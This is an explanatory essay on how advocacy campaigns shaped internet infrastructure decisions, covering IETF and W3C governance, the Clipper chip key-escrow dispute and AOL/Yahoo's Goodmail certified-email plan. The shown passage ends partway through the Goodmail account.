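# How civil-society campaigns have blocked or reshaped internet infrastructure, and what this means for AI agents

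## Who decides how the internet works

The internet is a collection of separately owned networks that exchange traffic by following the same technical rules. No government or company runs all of it. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) calls it a "loosely-organized international collaboration" that rests on voluntary adherence to open protocols, which are agreed ways for machines to format and exchange messages. People also share other layers on top of the networks, mostly without noticing, such as web browsers, email filters and the encryption inside phones.

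An infrastructure proposal is a plan to change one of these shared layers through a law, regulation, standard or product. Since the 1990s, coalitions of advocacy groups, engineers, companies and ordinary users have campaigned against a number of these proposals, and occasionally for one. Their chances depended a good deal on who made the decision. A proposal's venue is the place where it is decided, and a veto point is a person or body that can stop it by refusing. Venues differ in how many veto points they have and in whether outsiders have access to any of them.

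### Five venues

In the United States, where most of the well-known fights took place, a statute begins when a member of Congress introduces a bill. A committee chair can decline to schedule it, the leaders of either chamber can keep it off the floor, and forty-one senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers. Opponents have the advantage because a refusal at any of these stages can stop the bill. Members of the public have no formal role, but they elect nearly all of these officials and can call them.

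Congress leaves much of the detail to agencies, which write rules with the force of law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for example, regulates telephone and cable companies by majority vote of its commissioners. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones when it issues the final rule. It does not have to follow the majority of commenters. A court can later strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers or explained its decision badly, and later commissioners can repeal it by the same procedure that created it.

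Governments also shape technology as customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes specifications that federal agencies must follow when they buy computer equipment, and officials sometimes hope that the government's large purchases will lead the private market to follow them too. The public can comment on a draft, but private and foreign buyers have more power to refuse a specification because it does not bind them and they can buy something else. A White House policy, OMB Circular A-119, steers agencies towards standards that private bodies have already agreed on. APNIC's *Openness in internet standards necessary but insufficient* (2024), an article from the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, places the circular among several government texts, mostly about procurement and trade, that try to define an "open" standard.

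Engineers from different organisations write the specifications in voluntary standards bodies. The two most important are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which deals mainly with the protocols that carry data between machines, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which deals mainly with the technologies that make up web pages. Anyone can take some part in either, though it takes patience.

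The last venue is a dominant company's own product. A firm that runs the browser or mailbox most people use can change the internet for all of them with a software update, and it doesn't have to give notice or invite comments. Salz and Bradner acknowledge that a specification controlled by one vendor can become so common that people treat it as a standard. Only managers can refuse a change from inside the company, but any website, sender or rival firm whose cooperation it requires can also refuse, and competition authorities may step in later. Users can leave, or complain loudly enough that one of these parties refuses on their behalf.

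### How the IETF decides

The IETF dates from 1986 and has participants rather than members. Someone with a proposal posts an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing that expires after six months unless it is updated. A working group debates and revises the text, mostly on a public mailing list. When the group's chair judges that it has reached agreement, the draft goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of senior engineers who must approve every standard. The IESG announces a "Last Call" of at least two weeks, when anyone can comment. If it then approves the draft, the document is published in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. Salz and Bradner's draft restates and tidies rules that go back to 1996. Their slides for a July 2026 IETF meeting, *2026bis update*, listed a further round of review for the draft.

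The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) makes decisions by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains this practice, starting from the engineer Dave Clark's 1992 slogan, which includes the words "rough consensus and running code". A chair who wants to gauge a room may ask each side to hum, because nobody can count hums, and the result only tells the chair where to start the discussion. The useful question is whether anyone has an objection they cannot live with, and why. Consensus is "rough" when the group has honestly considered an objection and answered it, but the objector remains unhappy.

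Two of Resnick's examples show what this means for a campaign. In one, a hundred people support a protocol and a handful warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, however many supporters there are. In the other, an objector who has already had a proper answer recruits a hundred colleagues, some from the sales department, to repeat the demand. The chair asks each of them for new information, gets no reply, and may go ahead. In principle, then, an email drive should carry no weight at the IETF, but a sound technical point needs a reply even if it comes from a stranger who never returns. Resnick wrote the document because he thought working groups were drifting into counting heads.

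Anyone who thinks a group made the wrong decision can appeal, whether or not they took part. They can appeal first to the group's chair, then to the IESG member responsible for that area, then to the whole IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a second committee of senior engineers. The IAB's ruling on technical merit is final. The appeal must begin within two months of the decision becoming public.

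In August 2020 the IAB published RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, by Mark Nottingham, a web engineer who then sat on the board. It holds that when the interests of end users conflict with those of other parties, the IETF should favour the end users. Nottingham uses "end users" to mean human beings. The end users of a protocol for managing routers are the people whose traffic crosses the network, not the router's administrator. Even a person who appears in a photograph may count. He argues that engineers who believe they are making purely technical choices are also deciding what is possible on the internet, and that users will stop trusting a body they see as captured by vendors.

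Nottingham admits that engineers have no special insight into what is good for users, so he wants them to go out and ask. He recommends civil-society organisations as "a primary channel" for this, but warns that they rarely have the resources to participate broadly and do not necessarily represent everyone. An advocacy group can cite RFC 8890 as a reason to be heard, but would find it hard to win a dispute by citing it alone. The IAB issued it as an informational document, outside the standards track, and under it the working group has to discuss a claimed harm and agree that it exists. The principle also does not settle disputes in which both sides speak for users, which happen often. In those cases, Nottingham advises minimising the damage to whichever users would be hurt.

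### How the W3C decides

Unlike the IETF, W3C has members, which are mostly companies and universities but include some advocacy groups. Each appoints one representative to an Advisory Committee. Working groups of members' employees and invited experts draft the specifications, and the committee reviews them before W3C staff announce a decision. W3C's *Process Document* (2023) defines consensus as a substantial number of people supporting a decision and nobody sustaining an objection. If a group can't reach consensus, its chair can record a decision over dissent once the group has given the dissenters a fair hearing.

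The dissenters can next file a Formal Objection. This is the main way for outsiders to intervene, because any individual may object to almost any decision, whether or not a member organisation supports them. The objection must give reasons and should propose a change that would resolve it. Staff then have up to 90 days to find a settlement. If they fail, they convene a W3C Council, which draws on two mostly elected bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. The Council upholds or overrules the objection, by majority vote if it cannot agree. Members can then appeal, and if at least 5 per cent of the Advisory Committee backs the appeal, the whole committee votes on the decision. A revision that took effect in August 2025 (W3C, 2025) raised the threshold for appeal votes with low turnout and shortened the process for finishing a standard, but kept this structure.

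W3C's guide to Formal Objections puts the burden of persuasion on the objector. Someone who writes only that a feature is "bad for privacy" should not expect the Council to do the research. In July 2026, W3C's list of completed Council cases had ten entries. The Council had overruled the objectors in five of them and upheld one objection, to a plan to classify as obsolete the feature that lets a web page make a phone vibrate. In three more it unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation without full deliberation, and it delegated the tenth to the chief executive. The list understates what objectors obtain because it leaves out every objection that staff settled by mediation. It also gives little information about older disputes, because before the Council existed, W3C's Director and the two elected bodies handled objections separately.

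### Why a published standard may have no effect

Neither organisation can make anyone use what it publishes. Alvestrand (2004) wrote in *IETF Mission Statement* that an IETF standard sets out the agreed method for those who choose to do a particular thing, and that the IETF neither orders anyone to follow it nor checks whether they do. Nottingham took the title of his 2024 essay, *There Are No Standards Police*, from engineers' stock reply to newcomers who expect enforcement.

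A standard takes effect through implementers, the companies and projects that build it into their products. Standards bodies' procedures partly recognise this. The IETF usually requires no working software for its entry-level label, Proposed Standard, but for the higher label, Internet Standard, it requires at least two independent implementations that work together and are in widespread use. W3C asks for something similar. The exit criteria for *HTML5.3*, a version of the language of web pages, included evidence that independent products could implement each feature and work together.

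Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow users around the web, shows what happens when implementers stay away. Nottingham says the specification failed because participants could not agree on what "tracking" meant and because adoption was voluntary. He concludes elsewhere that the purest form of power in internet standards is a company's refusal to take part in a standard or implement it, especially when that company sits at a choke point.

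So the written rules omit an important veto, which belongs to the companies that make browsers. Almost all web browsing runs on software from a few companies, mainly Google and Apple, and a feature that the largest of them will not build is unusable for most purposes. A small browser's refusal matters less, although it can embarrass the others. A campaign can therefore lose every formal vote and still succeed if browser makers refuse to build the feature, or it can persuade a standards body and then see a dominant company ship the feature anyway.

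### Digital signatures

Several disputed systems depend on digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that is shared with everyone. To sign a message, the software combines it with the private key to produce another number, the signature, which is sent with the message. The recipient's software then checks the signature using the message and the public key. The check succeeds only if the signature was made from exactly that message with the matching private key.

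A toy example with small numbers shows how RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. The recipient raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to "5" in transit, the check would have failed. Anyone can split 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the private key, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to split.

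A valid signature proves that the sender held a particular key, but not who the sender is or whether they are honest. Any system built on signatures therefore needs a list that ties keys to names, and somebody to decide which names to trust. A paid email scheme of 2006, a Google browser proposal of 2023 and current work on identifying AI agents all rely on signatures, so they raise the question of who keeps the list.

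### Outcomes and cases

A proposal counts as blocked if its sponsor withdrew it, the deciding body rejected it, or nobody put it into use. It counts as reshaped if it went ahead with changes traceable to the campaign. A result counts as reversed if a later decision undid it, whichever side it had favoured. Withdrawal after a protest does not by itself show that the protest was the cause, since the sponsor may have run out of money or found that customers did not want the proposed product.

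The cases, by date:

- **1993–1996:** the Clipper chip, a US government encryption standard with key escrow, under which third parties keep copies of the keys so that authorities can obtain them.
- **2006:** paid certified email at AOL and Yahoo.
- **2011–2012:** SOPA and PIPA, two bills in Congress aimed at foreign websites that infringe copyright.
- **2012–2017:** Encrypted Media Extensions, a W3C standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers.
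- **2014–2025:** net neutrality, FCC rules against internet providers blocking or slowing lawful traffic.
- **2023:** Web Environment Integrity, Google's proposal for websites to request a signed statement about a visitor's device and software.
- **Since 2025:** Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard by which automated programs sign their requests to websites, including AI agents, which take instructions from a person and browse or buy on that person's behalf.

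## The Clipper chip: a government standard that buyers could refuse

The Clipper chip was a microchip for encrypting telephone calls. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, developed the underlying system so that police with a court order could still listen in. The White House announced the chip in April 1993 as a voluntary product, and ten months later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it as a federal standard. The administration did not ask Congress to require anyone to use the chip, so the plan depended on people choosing to buy it.

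The government acted when it did because of an AT&T product. By mid-1992 the company had finished testing the TSD-3600, a box that connects to an ordinary telephone and encrypts calls to anyone with the same box. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the government had approved for its own unclassified data. In the FBI's *Clipper Encryption* (1993), a secret briefing paper for the White House, officials called the box user-friendly and put its price at about $1,000, half what they paid for similar equipment. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who worked at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device* that the government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Officials persuaded AT&T to replace DES with the NSA's system and promised to buy a significant quantity of the altered boxes. Blaze remembers the NSA drawing up its plans in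 a hurry, but NIST told senators in *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) that key escrow had been in development for about five years.

### How the police would get the key

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, was secret. It was also symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. Two phones therefore had to agree on a new key for each call, called the session key, and the police needed a way to obtain it.

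Under the FBI's plan, two parties at the factory would each generate a random number 80 binary digits (bits) long on separate laptops. Another computer would combine the numbers and use the result to make a unique permanent key for every chip. Staff would then destroy the originals. Each chip left the factory with its key and an identification number inside it. Two custodians, called escrow agents, each kept one part of a copy of the key. Attorney General Janet Reno gave this job to NIST and the Treasury Department, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group.

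A secure call, and a wiretap on it, would then go like this:

1. The two phones agree on a session key, and their chips use it to encrypt the speech.
2. The chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own permanent key, adds its identification number, and encrypts the whole bundle again with a "family key" common to many chips. It sends this bundle, the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the call.
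3. Police with a wiretap order intercept the call and open the bundle with the family key. They can now read the identification number, but not the session key.
4. They show proof of the order to both escrow agents, who hand over their parts of that chip's permanent key.
5. The police join the two parts, recover the session key, and listen to the call as it happens.

Each key was split between two escrow agents so that neither could learn anything about it from one part alone. Suppose the key is a number from 0 to 99, say 42. One agent holds a random number, 77, and the other holds 65. Adding them gives 142, and dropping the hundreds gives 42.

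The split guarded against a single corrupt official but did less to prevent misuse after a key was lawfully released. An industry commenter pointed out that whoever obtained a chip's permanent key could decrypt everything that phone had ever encrypted or would encrypt in the future. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185* (1994), the notice that adopted the standard, that administrative procedures would deal with this and that later designs could add technical limits.

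### The government's case

Supporters argued from existing wiretap law, under which judges could already authorise police to listen to a suspect's calls. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) said that Clipper would preserve those powers without adding to them, at a time when drug dealers and terrorists could buy good encryption cheaply. The administration refused either to ban encryption outright or to say that every American had a right to an unbreakable product. It presented key escrow as the way to serve both privacy and policing.

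Law-abiding users also stood to gain from Skipjack, which had 80-bit keys, against 56 bits for DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so 24 more bits multiply the work by 2^24, or about 16.8 million. NIST invited outside cryptographers to examine the cipher under conditions of secrecy. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a study for the think tank New America, quotes the panel's estimate that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what trying every DES key cost then, assuming the cost of computing halves every eighteen months. One reason the government kept the cipher secret was that, if it were published, anyone could build a phone with the strong encryption and leave out the escrow.

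Dorothy Denning, the Georgetown computer scientist who led that panel, was the chip's most prominent academic defender. She argued that it would be folly to put all communications beyond lawful interception in a world of organised crime and terrorism. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, wrote in *Wired* that the critics wanted to make wiretapping impossible rather than rely on law, because they would trust no court, official or escrow agent. He called this "romantic high-tech anarchism" in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005) reprints.

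Critics such as Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a competent criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to. NIST replied that the administration wanted to make escrowed phones widespread and affordable. That would be a reasonable answer only if Clipper became so common that criminals used it without thinking.

Officials hoped that large federal orders would bring the private market with them, Kehl and colleagues write. The Attorney General would begin by buying several thousand devices. The FBI had planned to buy 9,000 for about $9 million, probably with the proceeds of seized assets. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) recounts that a company would need a compatible phone to talk securely to a federal agency, and that the White House expected other manufacturers to follow AT&T. NIST's standard made the purchases easier because agencies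 could now specify escrowed encryption without first waiving the requirement to use DES. But the standard did not require any agency to buy the devices, and businesses and individuals could ignore it.

### The opposition

NIST asked for public comments in July 1993 and received 320, of which 22 came from government bodies, 22 from industry organisations and 276 from individuals. Kehl and colleagues count two in favour. NIST's tally shows which objections moved which groups:

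| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| NIST had not published enough detail about the system | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| The government should guarantee that this was not a first step to banning other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| The standard would make US firms less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |

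The totals should be discounted somewhat, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had gathered 225 of the comments by email and forwarded them, and more than four-fifths of the responses from outside government repeated its points. NIST could approve the standard anyway, and did so in February 1994. Its deputy director, Raymond Kammer, acknowledged in NIST's press release that the "vast majority" of comments were negative, and said many came from people who did not believe the standard would stay voluntary. A few comments changed the text, but not always in favor of privacy. After one person asked for access to both sides of a conversation, NIST required both phones to use the same session key, so police would not need a second court order.

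Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an advocacy group, had already organised a letter to President Clinton in January 1994 from more than three dozen cryptographers, security specialists and privacy experts. The signers included Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ronald Rivest, who had invented much of modern cryptography. In *Request to withdraw Clipper* (1994) they complained that agencies more interested in surveillance than privacy had designed the plan in secret, and that critical parts were still classified. CPSR then invited the public to sign by email, and more than 50,000 people did, though many people still had no email and the organisers were telling supporters to get their parents an account first. In a CNN/*Time* poll that March, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip.

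Clipper's opponents did not always agree. In December 1993 a coalition of more than fifty companies and advocacy groups, coordinated by EFF, told Clinton that it could tentatively accept the scheme if it remained voluntary. Sobel circulated the sentence containing this statement to a mailing list of privacy activists (*CPSR Letter to Clinton*, 1993). EFF's McCandlish denied press reports of a deal and said that the aim was to lift export controls (*DPSWG Crypto-Policy Statement to White House*, 1993). Computing professionals also took different positions in June 1994. A panel of the Association for Computing Machinery set out the policy options without choosing one, while the association's policy committee called for Clipper's withdrawal (USACM, *Computer Policy Committee Calls for Withdrawal of Clipper*, 1994).

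Industry's main argument against Clipper was about exports. US law then classed encryption as a munition, and companies generally could not export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Many sold the same weak version at home to avoid making two. Clipper threatened to hurt exports further, because foreign customers were unlikely to want a phone whose keys the US government held. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market in June 1993, against 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, a cipher that American firms could not freely export. Twenty-six large computer companies criticised the plan through their trade body, and one of them was AT&T, the only manufacturer that had agreed to use the chip.

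The most damaging documents came out only in August 1995, when EPIC (1995) published FBI papers that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They included *Encryption* (FBI, 1993), a briefing by the FBI, NSA and Justice Department that reached the White House two months before the Clipper announcement. The agencies advised that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into all encryption products", and that this required legislation. The police and intelligence agencies therefore shared the critics' view that a Clipper chip people could refuse would not work. Yet in May 1994 a senior Justice Department official, Jo Ann Harris, assured senators that the administration had "absolutely no intention of mandating private use" of any kind of encryption. The briefing does not prove that she misled them, because the White House may have rejected the agencies' advice.

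### The retreat

In 1994 Blaze found that the chip's access mechanism could be defeated. On 20 July that year Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, whose district was home to Microsoft and who was negotiating with the administration over export legislation. Meeks (1994) reported in *Jacking in from the "Where's Middle Ground?" Port* that Gore confined Clipper to telephones. For computers and video networks, Gore promised a new escrow system that would be voluntary and exportable and would not depend on a secret cipher.

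The telephones sold poorly, although the known figures are plans and estimates rather than sales totals: the FBI's 9,000 devices, and a CPSR (1994) estimate that the government had ordered 10,000 chips by February 1994, with 70,000 purchases expected that year. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, but the finished device sold for over $1,000. Blaze recalls that no company except AT&T built a commercial product around Clipper, and that the government was the only major customer. Most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

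Key escrow outlived the chip by about three years. In July 1996 the White House proposed that trusted private companies hold the keys, and began to call the idea "key recovery". That October Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building key recovery into later products. Eleven firms, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on it, and membership grew past fifty, but the administration let the policy drop around the end of 1997. In September 1999 it removed nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption. Governments have since demanded access again in other forms.

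### Why it failed

Market conditions explain most of the chip's failure, though the policy needs a separate explanation. A buyer paid over $1,000 for a telephone scrambler that worked only with others of its kind, and the government held a key to it. Blaze blames both the price and the key escrow. Federal offices had little reason to worry about the government holding keys, yet they left most of their scramblers in storage, which suggests that demand was weak in any case. A comparison with the original DES model would help to settle this, but AT&T recalled that model soon after the Clipper announcement.

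Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow", and the timing partly supports this. An administration source told Meeks that the NSA had lost ground and credibility inside the government because of the discovery, and Gore's letter followed within weeks. Jarvis and Martin object that the administration was still pursuing key escrow in 1997 and that none of the people they interviewed named Blaze's work as decisive. The two accounts are compatible if the discovery sped up the retreat from the chip but did not end the key escrow policy.

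To explain why the policy ended, Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people who had taken part in the dispute. Eleven agreed to be interviewed, and all were asked the same questions by video in early 2021. Jarvis and Martin concluded that industry's export argument was most likely the deciding cause. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning gave it perhaps the largest role. William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, would not name a single cause but called industry's resistance important, because officials knew that key escrow depended on companies being willing to build it.

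The argument appealed to security officials as well as economic ones. If American firms could sell only escrowed products, foreigners would buy Israeli, Russian or French encryption, and the US government would know less about what they were using. Baker says that "nobody looked too closely" at whether escrowed products really were unsellable, and he suggests that a country such as Turkey could have held the keys to the products sold there. The interviews are good evidence that officials came to believe the export argument, but not that it was true.

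Jarvis and Martin also warn that secrecy laws still bind some former officials, that people may protect their reputations or old employers, and that some perspectives are lost. The interviewees were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier. Two of the eleven, including Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, had lobbied for the industry, so they were partly judging their own work. Former officials may be more comfortable saying they yielded to economics than to protesters. Still, McConnell was well placed to know, and the only interviewee who doubted industry's influence, Richard George, had worked on the technical side of the NSA.

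The spread of public cryptography had a smaller effect than its champions hoped. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), free software that lets anyone encrypt email. But even sympathetic experts found it too hard for ordinary people, and McConnell remembers it as "background noise" in policy circles. Baker says that if large companies had stayed out of encryption, the NSA would gladly have left small programmers alone, because it expected them to make mistakes it could exploit. Independent cryptographers probably mattered more as critics. In 1997 a group of them reported that building key recovery on the scale the government wanted was far beyond the field's competence. Jim Dempsey, then of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which coordinated the report, thinks it stopped officials from saying "trust us".

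Three people challenged the export rules in court while the policy was alive:

- **Daniel Bernstein**, a mathematician, wrote a short program that turned a legally exportable type of function into an encryption tool, and sued with EFF's backing in 1995 after years of failing to get permission to export it. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and later that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The government obtained a stay while it appealed.
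- **Phil Karn**, an engineer, asked to export a diskette containing code from a book that was already selling abroad. The State Department refused, and Judge Charles Richey dismissed his case in March 1996, holding that the matter was a political question.
- **Peter Junger**, a law professor, sued in August 1996 for the right to teach and publish encryption code without a licence when foreign students might be present.

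George thinks the rulings were the main reason the policy ended. McConnell, however, says his committee did not treat the cases as relevant in any of the briefings and policy papers it sent to senior officials and the president. When the administration dropped key escrow, the rulings conflicted and the appeal was still pending, so the cases were at most a growing risk. They also concerned export licences, so a final victory for Bernstein would not have determined whether people bought phones with Clipper chips.

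Pednekar-Magal and Shields (2003) gave more weight to Congress and foreign governments. As Jarvis and Martin summarise them, they argued that the White House withdrew Clipper because it knew Congress would otherwise end it by passing the SAFE bill, which would have loosened the rules on encryption. They added that wide support from other countries might have persuaded Congress to accept Clipper. Jarvis and Martin reply that SAFE was not certain to pass. Congress considered several encryption bills between 1995 and 1997, some strict and some liberal, and passed none. Their interviewees did not treat the deadlock as a major cause.

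That reply understates Congress's role. Gore made his 1994 concession in a letter to a legislator who was bargaining over an export bill, so a bill could have some effect without passing. The agencies themselves had also advised that escrow needed a law to succeed. In 1995 Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill, drafted with help from the Justice Department, that would have restricted encryption without escrow, as EPIC reported at the time. Congress passed neither side's bills, which hurt the government more because only it needed a new law.

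The explanation that credits foreign governments is also hard to separate from the one that credits industry. France supported the American position in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil-liberties grounds. In 1997 the OECD declined to endorse key escrow, and that October the European Commission explicitly rejected it. These decisions let officials observe what the companies had predicted about foreign customers.

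Activists' share of the credit is the hardest to measure because they worked with the companies. Baker says that Microsoft and other firms supported the civil-liberties groups for their own business reasons. He doubts that privacy groups could have won alone, but adds that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". George recalls that the administration gave up because so much of the country opposed it. NIST's table supports Baker on one point, since only 28 of the 276 individuals who wrote in raised the export argument that officials later found persuasive. Of the same 276, 200 wanted a guarantee that the government would not later prohibit other encryption. NIST answered them in February 1994 by pointing to the administration's public promise to propose no such law. A year earlier, the FBI, NSA and Justice Department had told the White House that key escrow could not succeed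 without such a law.

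## Paid certified email: bargaining with AOL and Yahoo

America Online (AOL) and Yahoo, two of the world's largest email providers, planned to let businesses pay for their messages to skip the spam filters starting in 2006. Goodmail Systems, a small Californian firm, would vouch for the senders and collect the money for the service, which it called CertifiedEmail. Clipper's critics could count on customers not to buy the phones, but email users had less chance to refuse this plan because AOL and Yahoo already ran their mailboxes.

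Email had become unreliable even for honest senders. *Postage Is Due for Companies Sending E-Mail* (Hansell, 2006), a *New York Times* report, cited an estimate that providers' filters caught about a fifth of legitimate mail. Phishing, in which criminals pose as a bank or charity to steal passwords, made people wary of the mail that did arrive. As a precaution, AOL hid images and disabled links in most bulk mail. It exempted senders on its Enhanced Whitelist, a free allowlist for those who drew very few complaints.

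### How CertifiedEmail worked

1. A company applied for accreditation. According to Seltzer (2006), in *Goodmail Is a Much Misunderstood Solution*, it needed a year in business, a head office in the United States or Canada, six months' history of sending from its own internet address, and a low rate of complaints.
2. Once accepted, it bought tokens, one for each message, at between a quarter of a cent and one cent. The largest senders paid least.
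3. Each message went out with its token, an encrypted code that served as Goodmail's signature.
4. The mailbox provider's software checked the token. If it was valid, the message skipped the first stage of spam filtering and reached the inbox with its images and links working. Users' own settings, such as accepting mail only from people they knew, still applied.
5. The inbox showed a special symbol, a blue ribbon on an envelope, beside the message.
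6. Goodmail passed more than half of the fee to the mailbox provider.
7. If too many recipients reported the sender's mail as spam, Goodmail could expel it. Livingston, in *How Good is Goodmail, Really?*, gave the threshold as 2.2 complaints per thousand messages.

At a quarter of a cent per message, a weekly mailing to 100,000 people would cost $250 a week, or $13,000 a year. At one cent, it would cost $52,000 a year. These figures assume that every recipient used a participating provider. Livingston reported that AOL addresses made up fewer than 13 per cent of the typical consumer list, so a sender who certified only those messages would have paid less than $32.50 a week at the lower price. John Levine, an email specialist, estimated in his blog post *How Bad is Goodmail?* (2006) that signing up and upgrading mail software would cost about $10,000.

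Large senders cared more about the price per message. Return Path's rival certification service, Bonded Sender, charged a flat fee of no more than $20,000 a year. Sending 10 million certified messages through Goodmail would cost at least $25,000.

### Should the sender pay?

Sending another thousand emails costs a company almost nothing, so it has little reason to drop people who no longer want them. Supporters of the fee hoped to change that. A Yahoo vice president told Hansell that he still received mail from lists he had joined three years earlier and had never answered. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, defended Goodmail in the *New York Times* in March 2006. According to Benton Foundation's *You've Got Goodmail*, she argued that senders should pay for email and be responsible for working out whether each message is wanted. In the short run, she expected providers to act for their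 customers, and to lose them if they did it badly. In a passage that Technology Liberation Front (2006) quoted, she expected recipients to eventually set their own prices. She agreed with the critics that most email would soon cost money to send, but thought this was right. Seven years later, Dyson (2013) still argued that the burden should shift back to the people who create the mail.

Most email specialists who defended Goodmail made a narrower case. Seltzer pointed out that unpaid mail would go through the same filters as before, with the same risk of mistakes. Levine disliked the incentives and thought the fee made sense only for valuable messages such as bank statements, where it would replace a paper letter costing 50 cents or more. He doubted that providers would start charging for ordinary mail, because customers could switch providers and one phone call from a grandparent missing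 the family photographs would wipe out the revenue from thousands of messages. His estimate fits the reported fee. A provider taking just over half of a quarter of a cent would earn little more than $1.25 per thousand messages, so a $5 support call would cancel the income from nearly 4,000.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy group that usually sided with digital-rights campaigners, cautiously supported the plan. It expected no harm to bulk senders who declined to pay "so long as the whitelists remain robust and intact", according to MediaPost's *Advocacy Group Supports AOL E-Mail 'Tax'*.

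The opponents' main argument was that the fees would discourage AOL from improving its spam filters. A company would pay to skip the filters only if they sometimes blocked good mail, so every improvement would make CertifiedEmail worth less. EFF (2006), the digital-rights group that had also fought Clipper, concluded that providers would have a reason to classify more mail as spam. Even without deliberately blocking good mail, AOL could earn more by leaving the filters' mistakes unfixed. In a reply to Dyson, EFF added that recipients often cannot know which messages they have missed, so they cannot punish a bad provider by leaving. EFF did not object to certification itself and said it would welcome competing certifiers. It also said AOL could run such a system without taking a cut.

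Others objected to the charge itself. An essay on the technology news site Slashdot, *What Happens If You Don't Pay for Goodmail?*, argued that customers had already paid their provider to deliver legitimate mail, so the provider was billing twice. In Princeton CITP's *AOL, Yahoo Challenge Email Neutrality*, the computer scientist Ed Felten accepted that the scheme rewarded providers for filtering too strictly, and compared it to network operators charging websites for priority. But he thought AOL and Yahoo should be free to try it because people could switch email providers more easily than internet connections.

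Whether the fee was dangerous therefore depended on whether customers would notice missing mail. Levine's grandparent would notice if the photographs she was expecting didn't arrive, but a subscriber to a charity's newsletter might not notice that it had stopped, and the campaign set out to protect that kind of mail.

### The DearAOL campaign

The first objections came from businesses. AOL began explaining the plan to bulk senders in January 2006, and the trade site ClickZ reported on 30 January that it would phase out the Enhanced Whitelist as CertifiedEmail came in. *AOL to Implement E-mail Certification Program* (Knowles, 2006) passed that report on to people who run mailing lists and suggested that they remove their AOL subscribers. Return Path, a Goodmail competitor with its own reasons to object, complained on CircleID that AOL was punishing companies that already did everything right.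 AOL had backed off by 9 February, according to *E-mail Executives Back AOL-Goodmail Deal* (Magill, 2006). Levine heard from AOL that the free lists were staying and believed that reporters had got the story wrong, but ClickZ maintained that AOL had changed its plan.

The DearAOL coalition launched on 28 February, nearly three weeks after AOL's retreat. EFF and MoveOn, a liberal group that campaigns through a very large email list, organised it with about 50 other supporters, including Gun Owners of America, the labour federation AFL-CIO and a support network for cancer patients. They called the fee an "email tax". The fact-checking site Snopes thought the tax scare came largely from misunderstandings of the plan.

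Within about a week the coalition had more than 500 member organisations, including pony clubs and babysitting co-operatives, according to EFF's *30,000 Email Users Sign Open Letter*. By mid-April EFF counted 600 organisations and more than 350,000 people who had signed letters to AOL. The signature count is hard to check. That month ClickZ's *California Legislator Hopes to Take AOL/Goodmail Discussion National* put the DearAOL petition at just over 41,000 signatures. EFF's larger total may include letters that member groups gathered through their own sites. Seltzer (2007), in *Goodmail, One Year Later*, found almost 46,000 names on the petition, but many were advertisements for drugs or car parts that spammers had entered.

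On 3 March, three days after the launch, AOL offered nonprofits that followed its rules on spam free help to join the Enhanced Whitelist, and said it would deliver their mail on the same terms as certified mail, without the ribbon. It also offered to pay the sign-up costs for nonprofits that preferred an outside accreditation service. ClickZ's *AOL to Offer Free Deliverability Services to Non-Profits* reports that Nicholas Graham, AOL's spokesman, said the company had been working on the idea for several weeks but that the outcry "accelerated its plans".

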